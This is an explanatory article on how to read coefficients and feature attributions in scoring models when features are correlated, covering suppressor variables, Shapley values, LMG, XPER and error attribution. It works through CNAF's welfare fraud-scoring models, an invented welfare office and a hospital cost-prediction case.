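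They also state that their rescaling leaves the ranking within each environment unchanged. Dividing the reward by its SD does preserve the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every feature, but standardising the features can change it, because each coefficient is multiplied by a different SD. For example, the use of bullet points is a yes-or-no feature. If 5% of responses in an environment contained them, the SD would be 0.22, and the standardised coefficient would be less than a quarter of the change in reward from using them, measured in reward SDs.

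Finally, each regression covers only gameable users in a single environment. Whether the user was gameable and whether the chatbot was a therapist are therefore constant within each regression and can't have coefficients, just as the housing supplement had no importance among the flagged claimants. Yet the simulated user's instructions depended on whether the user was gameable, and in a separate experiment in the same study, telling the Action Advice model it was a therapist was enough to remove the association between larger models and more harmful exploitation.

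## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

Every measure so far is based on the same β, so if β is a poor guide to what a feature does, changing the units, baseline or population won't help. Correlation makes β a poor guide because β is the change in the score when one feature rises and the others stay fixed, and correlated features seldom change one at a time.

### Two counts of the same months

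Suppose the welfare office has two records of how long people have drawn the benefit, one in its payment system and one in its case files. Both average 40 months with an SD of 30, and they typically differ by about a month. The claimant has 60 months in the payment system and 61 in the case files. Small accidents in the training data could give the developers any of these models, which all keep the intercept of −4 and the 0.5 for late declarations:

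| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, payment system | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| Coefficient, case files | 0 | 0.015 | −0.05 |
| Standardised coefficients | 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 2.4 and −1.5 |
| Her centred contributions | 0.60 and 0 | 0.30 and 0.32 | 1.60 and −1.05 |
| Sum of the two contributions | **0.60** | **0.62** | **0.55** |
| Her predicted probability | 23.1% | 23.4% | 22.3% |

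All three models flag her, but the explanations differ widely. Her late declarations contribute 0.8, slightly more than the payment-system count in model A and far more than either count in model B. In model C, the payment-system count contributes twice as much as her late declarations, and the case-file count seems to have lowered her score. An investigator who saw only that last figure might report that a long time on the benefit protects people from audits.

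The training data determine the sum of the two coefficients quite well but barely constrain the split between them. In a linear regression on these two counts, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 30 times as large as if the counts were uncorrelated. The coefficients of age and experience in scikit-learn's wage example changed sign between refits for the same reason.

### Importance across equally good models

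Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici (2019) proposed reporting this ambiguity in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling the feature's values among the cases and seeing how much the prediction error grows. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a good reference model's error. They call this range "model class reliance" and applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending.

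The office's two counts show why a range is useful. Among models whose two coefficients add up to 0.03 and whose scores typically differ from model A's by no more than 0.05, the payment-system coefficient ranges from −0.02 to 0.08, or from −0.6 to 2.4 when standardised. The two counts together have a standardised coefficient of about 0.9 in all of these models.

The range of a feature's importance across models can't explain the claimant's flag, because the office used only one of those models. It can help show whether the office needed the feature at all. An agency's claim that it needs a sensitive feature for accuracy is much weaker if some equally accurate model doesn't rely on that feature.

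### A feature that only cancels noise

Correlation can also give a large coefficient to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. One channel picks up the brain signal that researchers want to detect plus some interference, such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the interference:

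channel 1 = signal + interference

channel 2 = interference

channel 1 − channel 2 = signal

The best linear model has weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting channel 2 removes the interference exactly. Anyone who ranked the channels by the size of their weights would wrongly conclude that both contain the signal equally. If a surgeon used such weights to decide where to cut, the mistake could seriously harm the patient. Standardising doesn't help, because if the signal and the interference both have an SD of 1, the standardised coefficients are 1.41 and −1.

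Statisticians call a feature like channel 2 a suppressor variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains the effect as collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as the signal and the interference both influence channel 1. The signal and the interference are unrelated, but for a given reading on channel 1, higher interference means a lower signal.

A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the target condition, and the uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

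They recommend replacing each weight with the covariance between the channel and the model's output. In the first example the output is the signal itself, so channel 1's covariance with it is positive and channel 2's is zero. This correctly shows where the signal is, but covariance does not show which inputs a scoring formula uses. In the office's model A, both counts of months have practically the same covariance with the score, although one has a coefficient of zero.

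The weight of −1 on channel 2 therefore gives the effect of changing channel 2 alone, but not the effect of a change in the patient's heartbeat. If a technician mistyped the reading on channel 2, the output would change by the full amount of the error. If the patient's heartbeat became stronger, both channels would rise together and the output would stay the same.

### When a protected feature corrects a bias

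Suppressors also matter in discrimination cases. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute because the attribute predicts job performance or because the model uses it to remove an irrelevant influence from other features.

Suppose an employer's written test underrates the ability of applicants with a foreign first language by five points. The model calculates 0.1 × test result + 0.5 × foreign first language. If two applicants are equally able, and only the second has a foreign first language, they score 70 and 65 on the test but both get 7.0 from the model. If the employer deleted the language feature to make the model look neutral, the second applicant's model score would fall to 6.5.

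A coefficient on a protected feature may be all a court needs, but it doesn't prove that the group is worse off overall, because other features may move the score in the opposite direction.

### How explanation methods treat suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives mathematically how a range of popular explanation methods treat a suppressor. Its model has one informative feature, one suppressor and random noise that affects both. By the paper's definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, so a correct method would give the suppressor zero importance.

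Most methods gave the suppressor a non-zero importance. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and one of the paper's noise levels, the best model's weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor (own arithmetic from the paper's formulas). Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the rise in error, is 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. The suppressor also gets a non-zero value from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and from counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The methods that gave it zero, including the covariance method above, all used the correlations in the data as well as the model.

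One objection to the definition is that it excludes features that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose overpayments happened whenever exactly one of two partners declared a change of address, and never otherwise, and half of all partners declared one, independently of each other. Neither partner's declaration would be associated with overpayments on its own, so neither could count as important, although together they would predict every case. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and leave interacting features to future work.

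Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argued that the original examples of suppressors causing trouble were special cases with a weak signal. They added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in electrode recordings from one patient's brain, then trained two kinds of linear model to detect it. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of channels that contained it. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and widespread.

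They conclude only that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know when. They also kept the correlations between channels as they were in the one patient, and those correlations create suppressors. The study is therefore good evidence that large misleading weights aren't inevitable, but weak evidence of how common they are in welfare or credit data.

### Odds ratios that change direction in CNAF's table

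CNAF's table for DMDE 2018 makes it possible to see how much correlation matters in a deployed model, because it gives two facts about each category. One is the odds ratio, which holds the other features fixed. The other is the share of households in the category that had a large overpayment, which holds nothing fixed. Grömping calls these the conditional and marginal perspectives. In several rows they point in opposite directions:

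| Household's situation | Large overpayment | Comparison group | Unadjusted odds ratio | Odds ratio in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier DMDE check found nothing | 22.5% | Other files, about 11% | 2.4 | **0.8** |
| 38 to 53 recorded events on the file in 18 months | 20.8% | 0 to 6 events, 3.8% | 6.6 | **0.9** |
| 14 to 17 paper documents in 18 months | 22.7% | No documents, 7.9% | 3.4 | **0.7** |
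| Child with only one legal parent | 16.9% | Other files, about 11% | 1.7 | **0.7** |

The unadjusted odds ratios are our own calculations. For example, 22.5% corresponds to odds of 0.29, about 2.4 times the odds among other files.

The way these households were chosen for a check explains the seemingly absurd first row. An earlier version of the model had selected them because their files had features that go with overpayments, and many of them probably still had those features when CNAF built the new model. As a group, they therefore had many overpayments. But they had somewhat fewer than households with the same features that had not had such a check, which makes sense if an inspector had recently confirmed that everything was in order.

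Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The clean check lowered a household's score by 0.22, which is the answer for a household that asks how the check affected its score. An auditor who asks whether the system kept returning to people whom inspectors had already cleared needs the 22.5%. Standard logistic regression makes the average predicted probability in each category equal the observed share in the training data. If CNAF fitted the model that way, the average prediction for these households was about twice that for everyone else, even though the odds ratio was below 1.

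Not every reversal needs an explanation like this, because some may be noise. An odds ratio reported as 0.9 is close to 1, and without standard errors we can't rule out a true value above 1. The ratios of 0.7 are stronger evidence of a reversal, but the paper-document category contains only 2.3% of files.

### One trait, several features

Correlation also lets a model treat a group differently without a feature that identifies it. La Quadrature du Net found no feature for single mothers in CNAF's models from before 2018, but single parents still got higher scores in its simulations. It traced the effect to total household income and to the number of months the heads of the household had worked in the past year, which can be at most 12 for a single parent and 24 for a couple. La Quadrature du Net had to make many assumptions for these simulations, and it presents the scores only as indications.

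DMDE 2018 includes lone parents openly, but the indirect route remains. Take a lone parent who works full time at the minimum wage and a couple with children in which both partners do the same. If the earnings bands are annual earnings divided by the monthly minimum wage, the lone parent earns 12 and the couple 24. She is in the band with an odds ratio of 1.4, and they are in the band with 0.7. The gap in the scores is then:

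| Source of the gap | Odds ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family situation | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Household earnings | 1.4 / 0.7 = 2.0 | **0.69** |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.22 |

More than half of the gap comes from earnings, even though all three adults have the same job and wage. An auditor who read only the family coefficient would report half the real odds ratio. If the lone parent's child has only one legal parent, the odds ratio of 0.7 from the previous table reduces the total from 3.4 to 2.4.

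### Why deleting a sensitive feature may not be enough

Deleting the family feature from DMDE 2018 would remove the 0.53 but leave the 0.69. CNAF would then have to refit the model, and the remaining coefficients would take over part of what the deleted one did. In a linear regression with two features, the remaining coefficient changes as follows:

new coefficient = old coefficient + deleted coefficient × slope

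The slope is the average change in the deleted feature when the remaining one rises by one unit. Suppose the share of lone parents were 20 percentage points higher in the lower earnings band than in the higher one. Deleting the family feature would then widen the difference between the two bands by about 0.53 × 0.20 = 0.11, from 0.69 to 0.80 (the formula is only approximate in logistic regression). Couples in the lower band would also get the extra 0.11, so the deletion would shift some of the burden onto people who aren't lone parents.

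La Quadrature du Net warned about such substitutions before CNAF had published its new models. CNAF could, for example, remove minimum income and disability benefits from a model but keep a count of events connected with quarterly declarations. Only a few benefits require those declarations, so the count would still pick out many of the same people. The maintenance feature in CNAF's 2026 model seems to work as a marker for quarterly declarations, so the concern is realistic, although the feature isn't evidence that CNAF intended the substitution.

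To test for indirect targeting, an auditor can split the gap between the average scores of lone parents and everyone else into contributions from each feature, as with the flagged claimants earlier, to see which features produce it. The auditor needs to know who is a lone parent, even if the model isn't given that information. An agency that erases nationality or family status from all its records can no longer run this test.

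### Adding up contributions by group

The contributions of the two month counts added up to almost the same total in all three of the office's models, but the separate contributions varied enormously. This is another reason to report a single total for features that describe the same thing, as with credit limit, balance and utilisation. When the lone parent on minimum income in the earlier example is compared with the high-earning couple, months on RSA and household earnings together contribute 0.59 + 1.20 = 1.79, and her family situation contributes 0.53.

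Coleman also recommends grouping the categories of a single feature, since it makes no sense to ask how important "medium" is apart from "low" and "high". Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's results support grouping too. When they combined all the time points from each electrode, the similarity between the weights and the true signal rose from 0.66 to 0.84 for one of their models.

The results depend on how the features are grouped, however. A group's total can hide large contributions that offset each other, such as the 1.60 and −1.05 in model C, and a group with many features will often rank above a single feature. An organisation that wanted to play down the importance of income could spread the income features over several groups. Investigators should therefore fix the groups before they see the contributions, and publish each feature's contribution as well as the totals.

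### Should Shapley values follow the model or the data?

When features are correlated, there are two ways to calculate the expected score that Shapley values depend on. Interventional Shapley values fill in the unrevealed features with values from the whole population, as if they were independent of the revealed ones. Observational Shapley values fill them in only with values that are likely given the revealed ones.

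In the office's model A, the case-file count has a coefficient of zero, so its interventional value is 0 and the payment-system count gets the full 0.6. The observational values are different. If we first learn that the case files show 61 months, the payment system almost certainly shows about the same, so the expected score rises by about 0.6 before we see the payment-system count. Averaged over the two orders in which we could learn the counts, each gets about 0.3.

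Critics of the observational version object that it gives credit to a feature the formula doesn't use. Wilming and colleagues cite work by Janzing and colleagues that defends the interventional version on such grounds. Others object that the interventional version averages over people who could not exist, such as someone with 61 months in the case files and 3 in the payment system. According to Wilming and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee proposed the observational expectation for SHAP but approximated it with the interventional one because that was easier to compute.

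Neither version solves the suppressor problem. In the brain example, let the signal and the interference be independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. For a recording with a signal of 1 and interference of 2, the channels read 3 and 2, and the model outputs 1.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Observational | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

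The interventional version seems right for explaining one person's score, because a feature that the formula multiplies by zero did not affect the result. The observational version is more useful for finding proxies, because it can give nationality a value even when nationality is not in the model. But that value only shows that nationality is correlated with the features the model does use. An organisation could also exploit the observational version. If a sensitive feature has a large coefficient, adding a near-duplicate with a coefficient of zero would roughly halve the sensitive feature's value without changing anyone's score.

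### Dividing R² among the features

For a whole population, a similar method divides R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains, among the features. The method, called LMG after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, adds the features to the regression one at a time, records how much each raises R², and averages each feature's increases over all possible orders. The shares are never negative and add up to the total R².

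In the brain example, if the signal and the interference have equal variance, channel 1 alone explains half of the signal's variance, channel 2 alone explains none, and both together explain all of it. Channel 1 therefore adds 0.5 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, an average of 0.75. Channel 2 adds 0 if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters second, an average of 0.25. Wilming and colleagues report that Shapley values based on R² give a suppressor zero, but that is true only of a shortcut that reuses the full model's coefficients, whereas LMG refits the regression for every combination of features.

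An auditor can also apply LMG to the scores instead of the outcome. In the office's original model, months accounted for 84% of the variance of the scores when the two features were uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the variance would be 0.81 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.33, and the last term, 0.36, would come from both features jointly. LMG would attribute 68% of the variance to months and 32% to late declarations.

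When features are near-duplicates, LMG avoids the erratic coefficients but still splits importance between them. Coleman notes that as the correlations between all the features approach 1, each gets an equal share. A second count of months would therefore take about half of the first count's share, and the auditor would again have to treat the two as a group. Another method, PMVD, weights the orders so that a feature with a coefficient of zero gets no share, but the shares it assigns are less stable when features are correlated.

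LMG also becomes impractical for models with many features because it needs the R² of every combination of features. The 41 features of DMDE 2018 have about 2.2 trillion combinations, so an auditor would have to group the features or use an approximation. Grömping, who wrote software for these methods, recommends them only for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of how the variables affect each other.

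## Does explaining the score explain the failure?

A list of the variables' contributions explains why a model gave someone a high score, but not why the score was wrong. A correct flag can also do harm, for example when the welfare office stops a family's payments for weeks over a small overpayment.

Suppose the office looks back at ten flags. Inspectors found nothing in six cases and an overpayment in the other four:

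| Claimant | Months | Late declarations | Score | Overpayment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | −1.2 | No |
| B | 190 | 0 | 1.7 | No |
| C | 50 | 3 | −1.0 | No |
| D | 40 | 3 | −1.3 | No |
| E | 80 | 1 | −1.1 | No |
| F | 60 | 3 | −0.7 | No |
| G | 170 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| H | 40 | 4 | −0.8 | Yes |
| I | 50 | 3 | −1.0 | Yes |
| J | 60 | 2 | −1.2 | Yes |

Claimant A is the woman from the earlier examples. The office was wrong about her and right about J, but their files are identical, so any method that explains a score from the file explains both scores in the same way.

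### Comparing wrongful flags with rightful ones

An investigator can't find the difference between A and J in the model, but can ask how the six wrongly flagged claimants differ from the four rightly flagged ones as groups. For a linear score, the answer is exact. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between two groups' mean scores splits in the same way as the gap between two people's scores:

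mean score (group 1) − mean score (group 2) = β₁ × (gap in mean of x₁) + β₂ × (gap in mean of x₂) + …

This holds whether or not the features are correlated. The wrongly flagged and the rightly flagged both average 80 months, but the wrongly flagged average 2.0 late declarations and the rightly flagged average 2.5.

| Gap in mean score | Months | Late declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged minus average claimant | **1.20** | 0.80 | 2.00 |
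| Rightly flagged minus average claimant | **1.20** | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| Rightly flagged minus wrongly flagged | 0 | **0.25** | 0.25 |

Months on the benefit contributed most to the scores of both groups, but they explain none of the difference between the groups. It would be true to report that they drove the wrongful flags, but they drove the rightful flags just as much.

Ten cases are far too few to conclude anything about a real office. If the gap in months were still zero across thousands of flags, it would be a warning sign, because the model gives people with more months a higher probability of an overpayment. Overpayments should therefore be more common among flagged claimants with many months. The warning would apply only to flagged claimants, because months might still separate them well from everyone else.

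### What put a case over the threshold

A flag depends on whether a score crosses a threshold, so a feature that contributes little to the score can decide the outcome. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes such a case in the model that CNAF used from 2014 to 2020. Lighthouse and the newspaper Le Monde had obtained the model's full source code. One of its 33 variables was the number of months since the person last emailed CNAF. An email in the past two months lowered the score, a last email three to four months ago raised it, and after five months the score fell again.

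Lighthouse found that a file with a risk score (the model's probability) of 0.52 would not normally lead to an investigation, but could if the last email was three to four months old. The cutoff of 0.6 is approximate. Of the people CNAF flagged, 89% had a risk score of at least 0.6, and the real cutoff probably differed between local offices.

Raising a risk score from 0.52 to 0.6 takes an increase of only 0.33 in log-odds (own arithmetic), in a model whose coefficients ranged from −0.81 to 0.89. The same increase would raise a score of 0.33, Lighthouse's average for families with a stable income, to just 0.41. The email date would contribute equally to both scores but change the outcome only for the family at 0.52.

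### Counting the flags that disappear

An auditor can measure this effect across many cases by resetting one feature to a baseline value in every flagged file, recalculating the scores and counting how many flags disappear. In the table of ten, resetting months to the average of 40 leaves everyone with three or more late declarations above the threshold of −1.39. Resetting late declarations to the average of 0.4 leaves only B and G above it.

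| | Months | Late declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution to the ten scores | **1.20** | 0.90 |
| Flags that disappear, out of ten | 5 | **8** |
| Wrongful flags that disappear, out of six | 3 | **5** |
| Rightful flags that disappear, out of four | 2 | **3** |

The rankings differ because a flag disappears when the feature's contribution is larger than the score's margin above the threshold, however much larger it is. B and G have been on the benefit so long that they account for 8.4 of the 12.0 that months add to the ten scores, but for only two of the flags. A's margin is just 0.19, so either of her contributions (0.6 and 0.8) was enough to decide her case.

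The two counts add up to 13 because three flags, those of A, E and J, disappear under either reset. A worse problem arises when a flag survives either reset alone, because then neither feature gets any credit. For example, someone with 100 months and three late declarations has a score of 0.5. Resetting the months lowers it to −1.3 and resetting the late declarations lowers it to −0.8, but the flag remains in both cases. An auditor should therefore also reset features in pairs.

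The last two rows of the table matter if the office is thinking of dropping a feature. Ignoring late declarations would spare five of the six wrongly flagged people, but the office would also miss three of the four overpayments.

The test also assumes a fixed threshold. CNAF's inspectors work from a ranked list, and if they have time for a fixed number of checks, someone else replaces each person who drops off the list. The auditor should then count how many names change and identify the replacements.

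### Resets that describe nobody

A person can't have 0.4 late declarations, but this is harmless in the example because resetting to zero removes the same eight flags. Other resets combine values that contradict each other. If a model has one feature for having a partner and another for the partner being out of work, resetting the first to "no" can leave a single person with an unemployed partner. Lundberg and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a medical example, a patient who has anaemia but a normal hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells, which is low in anaemia).

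As with the two brain channels, changing one feature alone is the right test for a data-entry error but not for a real change in the claimant's life. To test a real change, the investigator can fill in values that fit the rest of the file, although *Explainable AI for Trees* warns that such tests give higher scores to explanation methods that assign importance to correlated features.

Even a realistic reset shows only what the model would have done. If A had filed on time, she might also have left the benefit sooner, but resetting only the late declarations would not show that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, says that confusing a feature's contribution with the effect of a real intervention is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

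### Dividing the error instead of the score

Another approach is to divide the model's error among the features. The error on a single case is its loss. A common choice for probabilities is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A had no overpayment, and the model gave that outcome a 77% probability, so her loss is 0.26. It gave J's actual outcome only 23%, so his loss is 1.46.

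The loss isn't a sum of terms, so dividing it takes Shapley values. With the average claimant as the baseline, the results are:

| Feature | Contribution to the score | Contribution to A's loss | Contribution to J's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.6 | +0.08 | −0.52 |
| Late declarations | 0.8 | +0.11 | −0.69 |

Both features made the prediction worse for A and better for J. Among 100 people with this file, the months would add 6.4 to the total loss of the 77 without an overpayment and subtract 11.9 from the total loss of the 23 with one, so they improve the predictions on balance.

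An investigator therefore learns little about one wrongful flag by dividing its loss among the features. Every feature that raised A's score also raised her loss, because the right answer was "no overpayment". The same happens if the investigator averages the loss over wrongful flags alone. Dividing the loss becomes informative only when the data include the cases that the model got right.

### Which features make a credit model accurate?

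*Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a model's overall performance. Its method, XPER, can divide many performance measures, including the AUC. The AUC of a credit model is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted has a higher score than one who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

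XPER measures what a feature adds to performance by comparing how well the model performs with each borrower's own value for that feature and with other borrowers' values. It averages this difference over all combinations of the other features. Unlike LMG, XPER never refits the model, so it describes the model the bank uses.

The researchers tested XPER on 7,440 car loans from an international bank, sampled so that 20% of borrowers defaulted. They trained a model made of many decision trees on 70% of the loans, using ten features, and it reached an AUC of 0.752 on the rest. Under XPER, the loan amount accounted for about 40% of the model's improvement over guessing, but it made up only 28% of the total average absolute SHAP value. The car's price was more than twice as important under SHAP as under XPER. Some features therefore change the predictions a lot without making them much more accurate.

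The formula for a linear regression shows how this can happen. If the features are uncorrelated, XPER's share of R² for a feature x is

2β × cov(y, x) / var(y)

where cov(y, x) is the covariance of the feature with the outcome y. A feature with a large coefficient gets zero if it has no relationship with the outcome in the test data.

But a value of zero understates the harm such a feature does, because its variation makes the predictions worse. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1. One feature has a standardised coefficient (β·SD) of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and another has a standardised coefficient of 0.3 and no correlation. Their XPER values are 0.72 and 0. The benchmark, which is the R² the model would have if no feature were related to the outcome, is −0.45, so the total R² is 0.27. Without the second feature, R² would be 0.36, but XPER counts this loss of 0.09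 in the benchmark. An auditor looking for harmful features therefore also has to test the model without each one.

Hué and colleagues also grouped borrowers by their individual XPER values and trained a separate model for each group. The AUC rose from 0.752 to 0.912, and the share of defaulters caught rose from 24% to 64%. But a borrower's XPER values depend on whether the borrower defaulted, so a bank could get the same benefit only if it could assign new applicants to the right group without knowing whether they would default.

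### Finding faults that the total error hides

*Explainable AI for Trees* divides a model's loss among its input variables to monitor the model over time. The researchers had four years of records on 147,000 hospital procedures. They trained a model on the first year to predict how long each procedure would take, then used the next three years to simulate deployment.

Two-thirds of the way through the data, the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped. The swap had no visible effect on the model's average error, because these two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss switched from negative to positive, meaning the feature had begun to make the predictions worse. Monitoring how often each value occurs might also have missed the swap if the hospital used both rooms equally often.

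The method also found two faults that the researchers hadn't planted. The error from the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply for a time because a broken link in one hospital's record system had left the field blank. The other fault concerned a heart procedure for atrial fibrillation, which became much quicker as the hospital changed its equipment and staffing. The feature that marked this procedure improved the predictions at first but was harming them by the end because what the model had learned was out of date, even though the data were correct.

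Newer tools extend the idea. *qshap* (2026) presents software that divides R² and each case's squared error among the features of tree-based models. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) divides the AUC among groups of cases instead of features, which suits an auditor who suspects a model fails for particular people. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracks changes in SHAP values to look for the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts.

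### When the model predicts the wrong thing

All these methods measure error against the outcome that the developers chose, so none of them will reveal that the developers chose the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial score that American hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for the sickest patients, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

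The model did not use race as an input. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the model correctly predicted lower costs for them. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

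Suppose two hypothetical patients each have five chronic conditions. One cost $12,000 last year, and the other, who struggles to get appointments, cost $7,000. A model predicts next year's cost, in thousands of dollars, as 0.5 + 0.8 × last year's cost, which gives 10.1 and 6.1. Suppose both predictions are exactly right. Last year's cost explains the whole gap between the two scores, and a method that divides the model's performance among its features would credit all of it to last year's cost, even though that feature keeps the second patient out of the programme.

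The group-gap formula fails too. If an investigator compares Black and white patients who have the same score, the gap in scores is zero, so the contributions add up to zero and there seems to be nothing to explain. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health, which the model didn't predict.

CNAF's choice of outcome raises a milder version of the same question. Its models predict large overpayments, but checks can also find underpayments. CNAF defends the choice by saying that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This is a reasonable argument for a tool meant to recover money, but a quarter of the money corrected by all of CNAF's checks in 2024 was owed to households. A model trained only on overpayments is not trained to give high scores to households that are owed money. CNAF says that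 the 2026 model also serves to identify such households.

### How many of CNAF's checks were wrong?

CNAF gave Lighthouse and Le Monde totals for more than 700,000 checks that its model had triggered since 2019. The household had to repay money in 35% of the checks, and CNAF owed the household money in 17%. Repayments averaged €821 per check, or about €2,300 per household that had to repay (own arithmetic).

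The proportion of these checks that count as wrongful depends on what a flag is supposed to mean:

| Meaning of a flag | Checks that fit | Checks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The household committed fraud (2024) | 7% | 93% |
| The household had to repay money (since 2019) | 35% | 65% |
| The household's payments were wrong in either direction (since 2019) | 35–52% | 48–65% |

The last row is a range because some checks may have found errors in both directions. The table still leaves out the large, lasting overpayments that CNAF built the model to predict, so even the 35% doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Each definition would also sort people differently into wrongly and rightly flagged, so the group-gap formula could give a different explanation of the failures.

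For comparison, about 15% of the random checks in 2016 and 2017 found that the household owed money. The model therefore seems to find repayments more than twice as often as random checks do, although the two figures cover different periods.

CNAF learns the truth only about households it checks, so results from flagged households can't show whom the model missed. Its random survey of 6,000 files a year partly solves this, because it includes households with low scores. But in 2024 the model led to checks on about 1.2% of households (own arithmetic). At that rate, a year's survey would contain only about 70 households the model would have flagged, too few to compare wrongful and rightful flags feature by feature.

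*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes watching for changes in the features' contributions, which an agency can still do without outcomes. The paper acknowledges that this method can't detect a change in how the features relate to the outcome. In the hospital, the method could have missed that the heart procedure had become quicker, because the model kept making the same predictions for it.

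Lighthouse could not get the results of individual checks, so it couldn't test whether the groups the model flagged most often made more mistakes, or whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. CNAF's director told Le Monde in 2023 that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. In April 2026, the Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* still called the evaluation of automation's effects on the people it targets deficient. CNAF must have the individual results, since it published totals from them, and it could use them with its own coefficients to calculate the gap between wrongful and rightful flags.

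## What replaces the coefficient when the model is not linear?

CNAF could publish a table of coefficients because its models are logistic regressions. Many deployed models have no coefficients to publish. A neural network can have millions of weights, none of which belongs to a single feature, and a model built from decision trees has only questions and cut-offs. In these models, the effect of one more month of receiving a benefit can depend on how many months the claimant already has and on everything else in the file. Researchers have found a substitute for each of the linear measures, but the substitutes have the same problems with units and baselines.

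### Slopes instead of coefficients

The usual substitute for the coefficients is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each feature. A slope is the rate at which the score changes when a feature rises by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model these slopes are the coefficients, but in other models they differ from case to case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient a natural analogue of the coefficients. The other measures carry over as follows:

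| Linear model | Non-linear model |
|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, β | Gradient |
| Coefficient times value, β·x | Gradient times input |
| Centred contribution, β(x − b) | Integrated gradients or SHAP |
| Standardised coefficient, β·SD | Typical size of the integrated gradients or SHAP values in a population |

Sundararajan and colleagues show how the gradient can fail, using a network with one feature:

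f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For x below 1, the formula reduces to f(x) = x, and from 1 upwards it gives 1, so the output is flat beyond that point. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out. But x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

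Whether a gradient of 0 is misleading depends on the question. Suppose the invented welfare office stopped counting months after the 48th. The claimant with 60 months would then have a slope of 0 for months, which is correct in that one month fewer would not have lowered her score. The slope would mislead her if she wanted to know whether her long time on the benefit raised her score. It did, because months add 0.03 × (48 − 40) = 0.24 more to her score than to the score of someone with 40 months.

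### Integrated gradients and SHAP

To answer the second kind of question, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method moves all the features in a straight line from their baseline values, b, to the case's values, x, and averages the slopes along the way:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average slope of feature i along the line)

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of 1, the contribution would be 0, because the output is the same at 1 and at 2.

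The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In a linear model the average slope is β, so the formula gives the centred contribution, β(x − b).

Integrated gradients can also divide up a probability. In a logistic regression, the slopes of the probability all change by the same factor along the line, so each feature gets the same share of the gap in probability as of the gap in log-odds. The average claimant's score of −2.6 corresponds to a probability of 7%, and the flagged claimant's −1.2 to 23%. Of the 16-point gap, about 7 points come from her months and 9 from her late declarations.

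For image models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. The formula then gives any pixel that is already black a contribution of zero, however much the network relies on that pixel being black. The same problem arose with the French lone parent's lack of earnings.

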